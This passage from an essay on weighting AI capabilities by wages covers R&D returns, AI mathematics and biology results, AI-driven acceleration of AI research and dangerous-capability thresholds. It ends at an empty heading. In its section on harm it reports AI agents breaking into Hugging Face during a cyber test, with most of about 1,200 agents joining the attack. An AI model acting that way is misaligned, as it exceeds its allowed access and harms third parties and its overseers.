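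William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gains from new technology, while consumers get nearly all the rest through lower prices. That fraction counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so its inverse is the wrong multiplier for scientists' pay. Suppose a company spends $10 million on research and earns $15 million from it, while everyone else gains $85 million. The company's $5 million profit is about 6% of the $90 million net gain, which would suggest a multiplier of 18. But the total benefit is $100 million, or ten times what the research cost.

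Research can also be worth less to society than to the company that pays for it. A new drug that is barely better than an old one may earn a lot by taking the old one's customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) distinguished this effect from the spread of knowledge by measuring separately how similar American companies were in technology and in the products they sold. Companies tended to gain from research by others with similar technology and lose from research by direct competitors. The gains were larger than the losses, and the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return.

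Doubling a 2% wage share raises it to only about 4%. The 4% is best read as a minimum, because the study mainly measures effects on other companies and misses much of what consumers and other countries gain.

### The Jones–Summers calculation

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared the whole economy's spending on innovation with the resulting growth, so they didn't have to trace individual spillovers.

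Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and spends $2.70 of it on R&D. If that year's R&D makes the economy 1.8% more productive, it adds $1.80 to output this year and every year afterwards, because people don't forget the new ideas. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent $1.80 a year is worth $36 today, since $36 invested at 5% would pay $1.80 a year. Each dollar of R&D therefore buys 36 ÷ 2.7, or about $13.30, of benefits. In symbols:

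*benefits ÷ costs = (g/r) ÷ (x/y)*

Here *g* is growth in output per person, *r* is the discount rate, *x* is R&D spending and *y* is GDP. Business-stealing and copying between companies don't need separate treatment, because gains and losses that cancel out don't appear in total growth.

The ratio of 13.3 is sensitive to every input. A discount rate of 7% lowers it to 9.5, and 3% raises it to 22. It falls to about 8 if ideas take ten years to affect output, and to about 10 with the newer R&D share of 3.5%. The formula counts the gain as a fixed number of dollars, but later growth would normally make the gain larger, which would raise the ratio.

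The most questionable assumption is that R&D causes all growth in output per person. Companies also become more productive by buying equipment, improving their management and learning from experience. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett credit R&D with only about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Putting that figure into the formula reduces the ratio to 3.

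Multiplying researchers' wage share by the ratio, then rescaling all shares to sum to 100%, gives the weight for research. With a 2% share and a ratio of 13.3, research counts for 26.6 and everything else for 98, so research's weight is 26.6 ÷ 124.6, or 21%.

| Growth credited to R&D | Benefits per dollar | Weight if researchers earn 1.3% | Weight if researchers earn 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (Erdil and Barnett) | 3 | 4% | 6% |
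| 0.7 points | 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 1.8 points (all growth) | 13.3 | 15% | 21% |

These weights can decide whether a system meets the Charter's threshold. Suppose a system outperforms people at work that earns 55% of wages, none of it scientific research. If researchers earn 2% of wages, the system's score falls to 51% with a ratio of 5, still a majority, but to 44% with a ratio of 13.3. Even the largest weight in the table is far below half, though, so a system that could do all of science and nothing else would not qualify under any of these weights.

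The method also divides the benefits of R&D evenly across each dollar of R&D spending. A dollar spent on a microscope gets the same credit as a dollar of salary, but only the salary counts toward the researchers' weight. If R&D got credit for all growth, and researchers got credit for everything R&D produces, their weight would be about 27%. But equipment such as microscopes also contributes to the results, and an AI system would need it too.

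### What would one more researcher add?

A ratio of 13.3 is an average over all R&D, so hiring another scientist wouldn't necessarily return 13 times her salary. Suppose a government funds ten projects that cost $1 million each, and their benefits in millions of dollars are 50, 30, 20, 12, 8, 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The average benefit is $13 million. If the government picked the best projects first, an eleventh would return less than $400,000 and lose money.

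Several research teams may also be pursuing the same discovery, in which case adding another mostly changes who makes it first. But governments and companies can't rank projects nearly as well as the example assumes. If they chose almost at random, the eleventh project would be about as good as the average one. The return to one more researcher is therefore probably lower than the average return, but by an unknown amount.

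Whether a definition of AGI should use the average return to research depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to describe how much of today's valuable work a system can do, the average is appropriate, because the system is taking over research that people already do. The return to one more researcher is a better guide to what a few extra AI scientists would add. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a million AI scientists would add working at once. They would quickly run out of the easiest questions, though they might also open up new ones.

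AI research is a special case, since better AI could speed up many other kinds of work, including more AI research.

### A few discoveries hold most of the value

The averages hide large differences in value between discoveries. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on the returns to patents and other innovations. The most valuable tenth of each set accounted for 48% to 93% of its total returns. These are private returns, and social value could be more or less unevenly distributed.

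Research can be weighted by its expected value or its realised value. Suppose 100 laboratories each run a $1 million project. One project will lead to a drug worth $1.33 billion and the rest will lead to nothing, but nobody knows in advance which one will succeed. The expected value of each project is $13.3 million. Weighted by expected value, an AI system that could run 99 of the projects as well as people do would cover 99% of the work. Weighted by realised value, it would cover none of the work if the project it couldn't run was the one that led to the drug, and all of it otherwise.

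Expected value is better than realised value for judging ability, because it doesn't reward luck. Wages resemble expected value in one respect, since employers pay scientists before anyone knows the results. But expected value depends on estimates of the chances of success, which are unreliable for original research. Realised value relies less on forecasts, but it may take decades to emerge. Number theory seemed useless for centuries before it became important in cryptography.

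Skewed values also make sampling difficult. If evaluators tested a system on ten of the 100 projects, they would miss the valuable one 90% of the time and see only projects that produced nothing, even if the system's research was excellent. A benchmark whose tasks mostly have similar values, such as a set of bookkeeping jobs, doesn't have this problem.

### Proofs with a cost but no price

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to identify AI's successes, because software can check a proof, but it is also one of the hardest to put a price on. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark based on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. AI systems must write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for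 mathematics, and a program then checks every step.

Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, while the other four systems solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five. The cost of a solution depends heavily on which attempts one counts:

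| What the cost includes | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | $47–$1,384 |
| The whole benchmark run, divided by two | about $10,000 |
| All attempts, divided by five | over $44,000 |

The last figure is the most relevant to someone who wants a new result and doesn't know which problems AI can solve. None of the three figures measures what a proof is worth. If computing became ten times cheaper, a value based on cost would fall by 90%, even though the theorem would be just as important.

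Writing proofs in Lean also accounts for some of the cost. OpenAI's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but 1.2 million lines when a later project translated it into Lean. Most of that length was needed because Lean's library lacked a known result that the paper could cite.

Wages are also a poor measure of the value of mathematical research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 2,030 people in the occupation "mathematicians", and they earn 0.002% of total wages. Adding university mathematics teachers raises the share to 0.04%. A system that outperformed all of them would therefore gain less than 0.05 percentage points on a wage-weighted score. Applying the R&D multiplier of 13.3 would raise the gain to about half a point, but that multiplier was calculated for R&D as a whole and may be far too high or too low for pure mathematics.

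Mathematicians judge importance by measures other than economic value. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a list of problems chosen so that any solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Erdős offered cash prizes in amounts that reflected how important or difficult he thought a problem was, but the list includes many problems with no prize and omits some with large ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate collection of open problems that uses mathematicians' opinions to sort results into tiers of significance. Such opinions can rank theorems against each other, but they don't show how much a theorem is worth compared with other work, such as preparing tax returns.

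Counting solved problems equally would be worse. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many of the Erdős problems AI had previously solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known methods. Others were famous, and their solutions were a major advance for AI. Even a famous problem can be solved with a small trick that everyone had missed, so experts may need time to decide whether a proof contains an important new idea.

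The results have also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That is strong evidence of AI's progress in mathematics, but it would barely affect a score based on wages.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Biology has clearer commercial uses than pure mathematics, but a biological discovery can be just as hard to value. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and chose 20 enzymes for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found short, repeating stretches of DNA next to the gene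 for one enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. A biochemist earns about $130,000 a year on average, so GDPval's method of multiplying time by wages would value one to three months of this work at roughly $11,000 to $32,000. If the system led to a new treatment for genetic diseases, its value could run into billions of dollars, but it might also lead to nothing. Anthropic didn't know what the system does, and the results had not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called them "very interesting preliminary results" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

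Scripps News also reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which can differ from the discovery's value. A cheaper gene-editing tool could help patients but hurt companies with older tools. The shares may also have fallen for unrelated reasons.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on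 user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

The dispute affects how much value to credit to Claude. If nobody else would have found the system, Claude deserves credit for its full value. If Mestre's team would have published it a year later, Claude made it available a year sooner, which at a 5% discount rate is worth slightly less than 5% of the discovery's total value. The same reasoning applies to scientists, since several teams often approach a discovery at once. Hindustan Times reports that a group at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

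Being first matters less for a definition of AGI. If Claude found the pattern without seeing Mestre's results, it showed the same ability whether or not he had found it earlier. If those results had guided Claude, its discovery would be much weaker evidence of ability, even if it turned out to be worth billions. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by giving a system data that nobody has studied, but they would still have to wait to learn what the findings are worth.

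### Is broad automation worth more than automated research?

Many AI executives expect research to be the main source of AI's benefits, but Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Their argument comes close to a defence of economic weighting. To produce the most value, they write, "you should automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy".

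Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth in US labour productivity, which rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that publicly funded research raises the total to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment. Companies also spend more on capital investment than on private R&D, about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion.

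Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has produced better equipment to buy. In standard growth models, a 0.4-point rise in total productivity eventually raises growth in output per worker by about 0.6 points once this extra investment is included. That would make R&D responsible for nearly a third of the growth. Companies' spending reflects what is profitable for them, so it can't show that the spillovers are small. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that spillovers could explain why companies spend so little on R&D, but they doubt that research accounts for most of the growth in total productivity, because many other things affect it.

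Erdil and Barnett's estimates also imply that research deserves more weight than researchers' pay would give it. They calculate that a 1% increase in labour across the economy raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. But the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so research is worth about four times as much as other work per dollar of pay. The multiple would be about ten if R&D drove all growth in total productivity, an assumption they mention but consider unsupported. A score based on wages would therefore give research too little weight, even if they are right that automating everything else would be worth more in total.

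Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time AI can do everything scientific research requires, it will be able to do most ordinary jobs too. Besides reasoning, scientists handle samples, operate instruments and coordinate long projects. Of 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, Erdil and Barnett judged that only six require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and those six include only one of the five most important tasks.

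The enzyme search fits this account because human scientists ran all the laboratory experiments, but the Erdős problems don't, because proving theorems requires no laboratory. The task ratings are also the authors' own guesses, made before AI agents became much better at using computers.

Critics reply that research can speed up without being fully automated. If AI makes a chemist's planning and analysis ten times faster, she may get through more useful experiments even though she still runs them by hand. Erdil and Barnett point out that earlier software and laboratory equipment automated parts of research without causing explosive progress, and they take this as a sign that research tasks depend on each other. The critics answer that research with those tools was still limited by scientists, who take decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day, whereas a company can copy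 an AI system as many times as it can afford to.

Another reply is that companies may automate research early because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. This is plausible where ideas are cheap to test, as in mathematics or computing, but less so where each test requires a clinical trial.

If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, a system that can do all scientific research will pass the Charter's threshold through ordinary work anyway, so the weight on research will matter little for it. The weight matters more for systems like those of 2026, which can prove some theorems and search DNA databases but can't run a laboratory. Giving such a system the full 21% would exaggerate what it can do, so the weight has to be divided among research tasks, just as a salary has to be divided among the tasks of a job. Nobody has separately measured the social return to a proof, a database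 search or a well-run experiment.

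## Why do AI research and dangerous capabilities weigh so little?

The occupation closest to AI research in American wage statistics, "computer and information research scientists", earns about 0.05% of all wages, so an AI system that outperformed everyone in it would gain about 0.05 percentage points on a wage-weighted score. If the system also outperformed every information security analyst and every microbiologist, it would gain about 0.3 points in total. AI developers still test with special care for capabilities in AI research, cyberattacks and biological weapons, because progress in AI research could speed up progress in every other domain, and an attack can do far more damage than anyone earns from it.

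### Three small occupations

| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay | Wage bill | Wage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7bn | 0.05% |
| Information security analysts | 200,000 | $129,180 | $25.8bn | 0.24% |
| Microbiologists | 25,000 | $100,000 | $2.5bn | 0.02% |

The shares are fractions of the $10.85 trillion American wage bill for May 2025. Wagedex, a site that republishes government pay data, gives the mean pay of the research scientists and the median pay of the security analysts. The research scientists' headcount comes from MyMajors' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*. The other headcounts and the microbiologists' pay are assumed round numbers, probably a little high.

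Computer research scientists are a poor match for AI researchers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* shows that 28% of computer research scientists worked for the government, earning an average of $120,190. Only 1,160 worked in the industry that includes web search companies, where the average was $287,180. Employers probably report many of the people who build AI as software developers, an occupation with about 1.65 million workers. But a better count would hardly change the result. If 10,000 AI researchers earned $1 million each, their wage share would be only 0.09%.

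Wages are also a minority of the cost of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Most of the rest went to computing.

The other two occupations are even worse stand-ins. Security analysts defend networks, while attackers are mostly criminals, soldiers or spies, whose income doesn't appear in a survey of civilian employers. Most microbiologists study or test for microbes in food, water or patients, whereas someone making a biological weapon would work in secret, perhaps unpaid. One could estimate what criminals earn from ransomware, but that wouldn't measure the damage they cause.

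### Could AI research speed up everything else?

Suppose AI systems as a group gain five percentage points a year on a wage-weighted score. Then a company builds a system that can do only AI research, and it doubles that pace. The new system scores 0.05%, but after a year the other systems score five points higher than they would have without it, a gain 100 times the new system's score. Other research also has wide benefits, but AI research can give AI systems the ability to do another job.

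Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to do this research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

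Anthropic built the index, a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index covers only Anthropic, which also did the measuring. It measures shares of work, which don't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also halved the time needed for another 64%, research would go 2.4 times as fast.

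METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to try to measure how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that their benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered that figure very uncertain. If it is right, the pace would have risen only to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

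METR also warned that its benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because their tasks are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

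Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered casually and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already disputed an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, with a best guess that AI sped up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55.

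### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

AI could double the pace of research once and then have little further effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask when "self-sustaining acceleration" would occur, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

Suppose researchers make AI training twice as efficient, and the better AI that results helps them find further improvements. Acceleration sustains itself only if the flow of improvements more than doubles, because they now add to a base twice as large. If the flow rises to 1.5 times its old level, the growth rate falls by a quarter, while a rise to 2.3 times increases the growth rate by 15%.

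Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product:

*return to research × effect of AI's abilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI's abilities > 1*

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Because the terms multiply, a weak response at any stage can stop the process. For example, better AI might add little research effort if scientists have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

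From the available data, they estimate that the condition holds if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%. By this calculation, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic, because the company was also adding other resources during that time.

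The gap between 9% and 15% doesn't guarantee that the threshold is far away. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But they also list several ways it could fizzle out. Suppose the compute used for training is split evenly between two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls only from 100 units to 55, and can't fall below 50 unless the other process improves too.

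Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. A computer can check in minutes whether new code runs faster, but no such test shows whether a manager handled a dispute well. If only the narrow abilities accelerated, the other systems in the example would keep gaining five points a year, and the AI researcher would contribute almost nothing beyond its own 0.05%.

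There is therefore good reason to define AGI without crediting a system for what it may help to build. If faster research produces systems that can do more jobs, those systems will score higher once they can do them. But a government deciding how closely to watch AI research can't wait for those higher scores, so the 0.05% figure is useless for that decision.

### Why doesn't harm scale with pay?

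Pay depends on what an employer gains from someone's work, so weighting capabilities by pay leaves out what victims lose when those capabilities are used for harm. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers and collect a $1 million ransom, and the shutdown costs the hospital and its patients $50 million. Even a weight based on the criminals' income would miss 98% of the damage, and it would miss all of it if they wanted only to destroy and collected no ransom.

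AI agents can cause damage without anyone hiring them to do it, so wage data don't capture this kind of work, however capable the agents are. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

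Jones argues that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up the risks, since breaking one can stop everything that depends on it. His example is someone using an AI system with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The model that limits the gain from unlimited software can also illustrate the damage. If a sector starts with 2% of the economy and σ = 1/2, then:

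*new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02/x)*

Here *x* is the sector's new output divided by its old output.

| What happens to the sector | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Output becomes unlimited | +2% |
| Output doubles | +1% |
| Output halves | −2% |
| Output falls by 90% | −15% |
| Output falls by 99% | −66% |

Weighting the sector by its share of the economy would predict a loss of only 1.8% from the 90% fall. The model probably exaggerates the harm from a short outage, since companies have backups and people can postpone some work. If the 90% fall lasted one week, the loss would be about 0.3% of a year's output. The model also leaves out deaths, which would matter most in a biological attack.

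Defenders might use the same AI abilities to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The harm a capability causes therefore depends on who has access to it and how quickly defenders respond, and neither affects wage shares much.

### Separate thresholds instead of a weighted sum

Developers' safety frameworks avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An AI system that crosses one needs safeguards against that danger, even if it scores poorly on other tasks, such as bookkeeping.

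A wage-weighted sum can easily hide such a system. Suppose three AI systems outperform people in the following shares of paid work:

| | Ordinary office work | AI research, security and microbiology | Total score | Danger thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5.0% | 0% | 5% | None crossed |
| System B | 4.7% | 0.3% | 5% | May cross all three |
| System C | 60% | 0% | 60% | None crossed |

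System B scores 5% and may cross three danger thresholds, while System C does "most" paid work and crosses none. The total score can't be used to tell System B apart from System A, which is harmless.

Giving the three small occupations larger weights would be a clumsy solution, because the score would no longer measure generality in any useful sense. For System B to reach 50%, each dollar of pay in those occupations would have to count as about $300. They would then make up nearly half of the total weight, and being able to do almost every office job would matter less than being able to do microbiology and two kinds of computer work.

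A system may be dangerous without outperforming a professional. Some thresholds depend on whether AI would help an untrained person do something they couldn't do alone. Like the exposure indices, these compare people with AI to people without it, so a system that was worse than every microbiologist could score zero on a wage-weighted measure and still meet such a threshold.

Something close to this has already happened. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" biological threshold as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The same product later earned only 0.4% of the available money on the Remote Labor Index, though it would probably have done better on office tasks.

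*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. A model meets it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects twice the normal pace of progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

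On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress.

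Even in retrospect, it was difficult to judge whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed it by July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, just short of the doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

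Under its policy, Anthropic responds to this risk mainly by monitoring more closely. It plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic can take these measures without deciding how much AI research is worth compared with nursing.

Thresholds have problems too. Two systems at 1.97 and 2.01 times the normal pace are almost equally worrying, but only the second crosses a threshold of two. Several abilities could also be more dangerous together than any one alone, and separate tests might miss the combination. The companies write most of these rules themselves and judge whether they have met them.

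### Wages are observed, strategic weights are forecasts

Defenders of wage weights can reply that microbiologists' earnings are easy to look up, while a weight for strategic importance depends on forecasts that experts dispute. Suppose someone weights biology by the expected damage from a biological attack that would cause $1 trillion in losses. If the attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $1 billion, or about 0.01% of the American wage bill. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $100 billion, or 0.9%, so disagreement about the probability alone can change the weight a hundredfold.

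Such forecasts are also easy to bias. A company may benefit from the belief that its research is accelerating when it is preparing to sell shares, or from the opposite belief when it is trying to avoid regulation. Wage weights at least prevent people from choosing the number that suits them.

This is a good reason to keep speculative weights out of a definition of AGI, but it doesn't show that the wage share measures strategic importance. The 0.05% is a fairly accurate estimate of computer research scientists' share of wages. It doesn't measure feedback or damage, so using it to weight them amounts to predicting that they hardly matter, a prediction nobody has defended.

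Better data could settle some of the dispute about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up progress in AI's capabilities more than safety research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

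The case for a larger weight would be strongest if independent researchers with full access found that the return, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 9%, had risen above 15%. Scores on benchmarks of varied paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, would also need to rise faster as a result, because faster progress only in coding and mathematics would not affect most of the wage bill.

The most useful evidence about dangerous capabilities would come from controlled trials in which people with an AI system and similar people with only ordinary tools attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If the AI users did no better, that would be a reason to lower the weight. Records of real attacks would also help, especially if they showed what the victims lost and whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

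## What valuable work do wages and GDP leave out or misprice?

A nanny's pay counts towards both the wage bill and GDP, but a father who does the same work for his own children adds nothing to either. If two neighbours paid each other $20,000 a year to mind each other's children, the wage bill would rise by $40,000 without any child getting more care. Economic weights therefore depend on whether work is paid, as well as on what it achieves. Even when work is paid, the pay can be well above or below what the worker contributes.

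### How much is unpaid household work worth?

Household production is economists' term for unpaid work at home, such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026), a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, estimates that household production made up 16% of "extended GDP" in 2024. Extended GDP is GDP plus household production, so that is about 19% of ordinary GDP. Household production's share of consumption was higher, at 30%, because GDP also includes things like investment, which households don't produce at home.

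An activity counts if the household could have hired someone else to do it. Cooking counts, but sleeping and watching a film don't. Preparing meals is the largest part of the total, at 24%, while childcare makes up 12% and care for adults 3%. The childcare figure is probably too low, because BEA (2022) leaves out time when people look after children while mainly doing something else, such as cooking dinner.

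There are two common ways to price this work. Replacement cost is what the household would have to pay someone else to do it. The forgone wage, or opportunity cost, is what the person doing it could have earned in that time.

Suppose an accountant who earns $40 an hour takes an hour off to look after her son. The median American childcare worker earns $16.82 an hour, according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, so the accountant's hour of care is worth $16.82 at replacement cost and $40 at her forgone wage. If her husband, a cashier who earns $15 an hour, provides the same care instead, the replacement cost is still $16.82, but the forgone wage falls to $15.

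The choice of method also makes a large difference to national totals. *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household work in Canada* (Besporstov and Sinclair) puts unpaid household work in 2019 at 25.2% of GDP by replacement cost and 37.2% by forgone wages. Figures from Statistics Canada imply that the average hour was worth C$18.41 by replacement cost and C$27.23 by forgone wages. Forgone wages are higher because they include the pay of doctors and executives, whereas replacement cost is based on the pay of people hired to do household work.

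Replacement cost also depends on judgement, since there is no agreed list of replacement occupations. An earlier Canadian study included teachers and nurses, but Besporstov and Sinclair left them out because hiring a nurse isn't a realistic substitute for some of the care that relatives give. Leaving them out lowered the average wage they used.

Replacement cost is the better choice for scoring AI, because what a child gets out of an hour of care doesn't depend on the parent's salary. The argument for forgone wages is that if the accountant was free to work but stayed home, she must have valued the hour at no less than the $40 she could have earned. But part of that value may have been time with her son, which she would lose if a machine took over.

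Including unpaid work would change an AI system's score a great deal. Wagedex's *Childcare Worker Salary* lists 518,910 American childcare jobs with average pay of $35,030, which comes to about $18 billion, or 0.17% of all wages. Bridgman's tables value unpaid childcare at $667 billion, about 37 times as much, and all household production at roughly $5.6 trillion, which is mostly labour but includes the use of cars and appliances. Adding household production to the wage bill of $10.85 trillion would raise childcare's weight to about 4%.

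A system that outperforms people at 55% of paid work but at no work in the home would then score 36%. It would need to outperform them at 76% of paid work to reach 50%. Whether such a system counts as AGI could therefore depend solely on whether the Charter's "economically valuable work" includes unpaid work.

### What do people get without paying for it?

Consumer surplus is the value people receive from a product above what they pay. Someone who would have paid $30 for a $20 haircut gets a surplus of $10, but only the $20 enters GDP. If a product is free, all of its value to the user is surplus.

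Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year. The estimate comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 users in an online survey whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each amount, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the average value per user and scaled it up:

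*$124.50 a month × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion a year*

The median was only about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the total. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. If the seven offers were equally common, only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and around 33 of them refused it. The $172 billion estimate therefore depends heavily on a few dozen answers. It could also be too low, since some of those people might have refused $1,000.

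The survey has other weaknesses. People may answer a hypothetical question differently than if they really had to give something up. Those who take online surveys may also be keener on digital tools than other AI users are. Losing AI for a year might be worse than losing it for twelve separate months, which would make the estimate too low. But nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of its value to them may already show up in their pay.

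The estimate is also changing quickly. Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), although a small survey that December found a median value of 52 cents a month. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer total of $183 billion for July 2026. The total has risen since March because the number of users grew, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

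These figures suggest that prices and wages miss much of what AI does for people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, less than a tenth of their figure for American users alone. The most common use in their survey was looking for information. If someone who asks a chatbot about a noisy boiler would never have called a plumber, no wage reflects the value of the answer. The figures don't show that AI outperforms anyone, since people would also want money to give up coffee for a month.

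### Why does pay differ from contribution?

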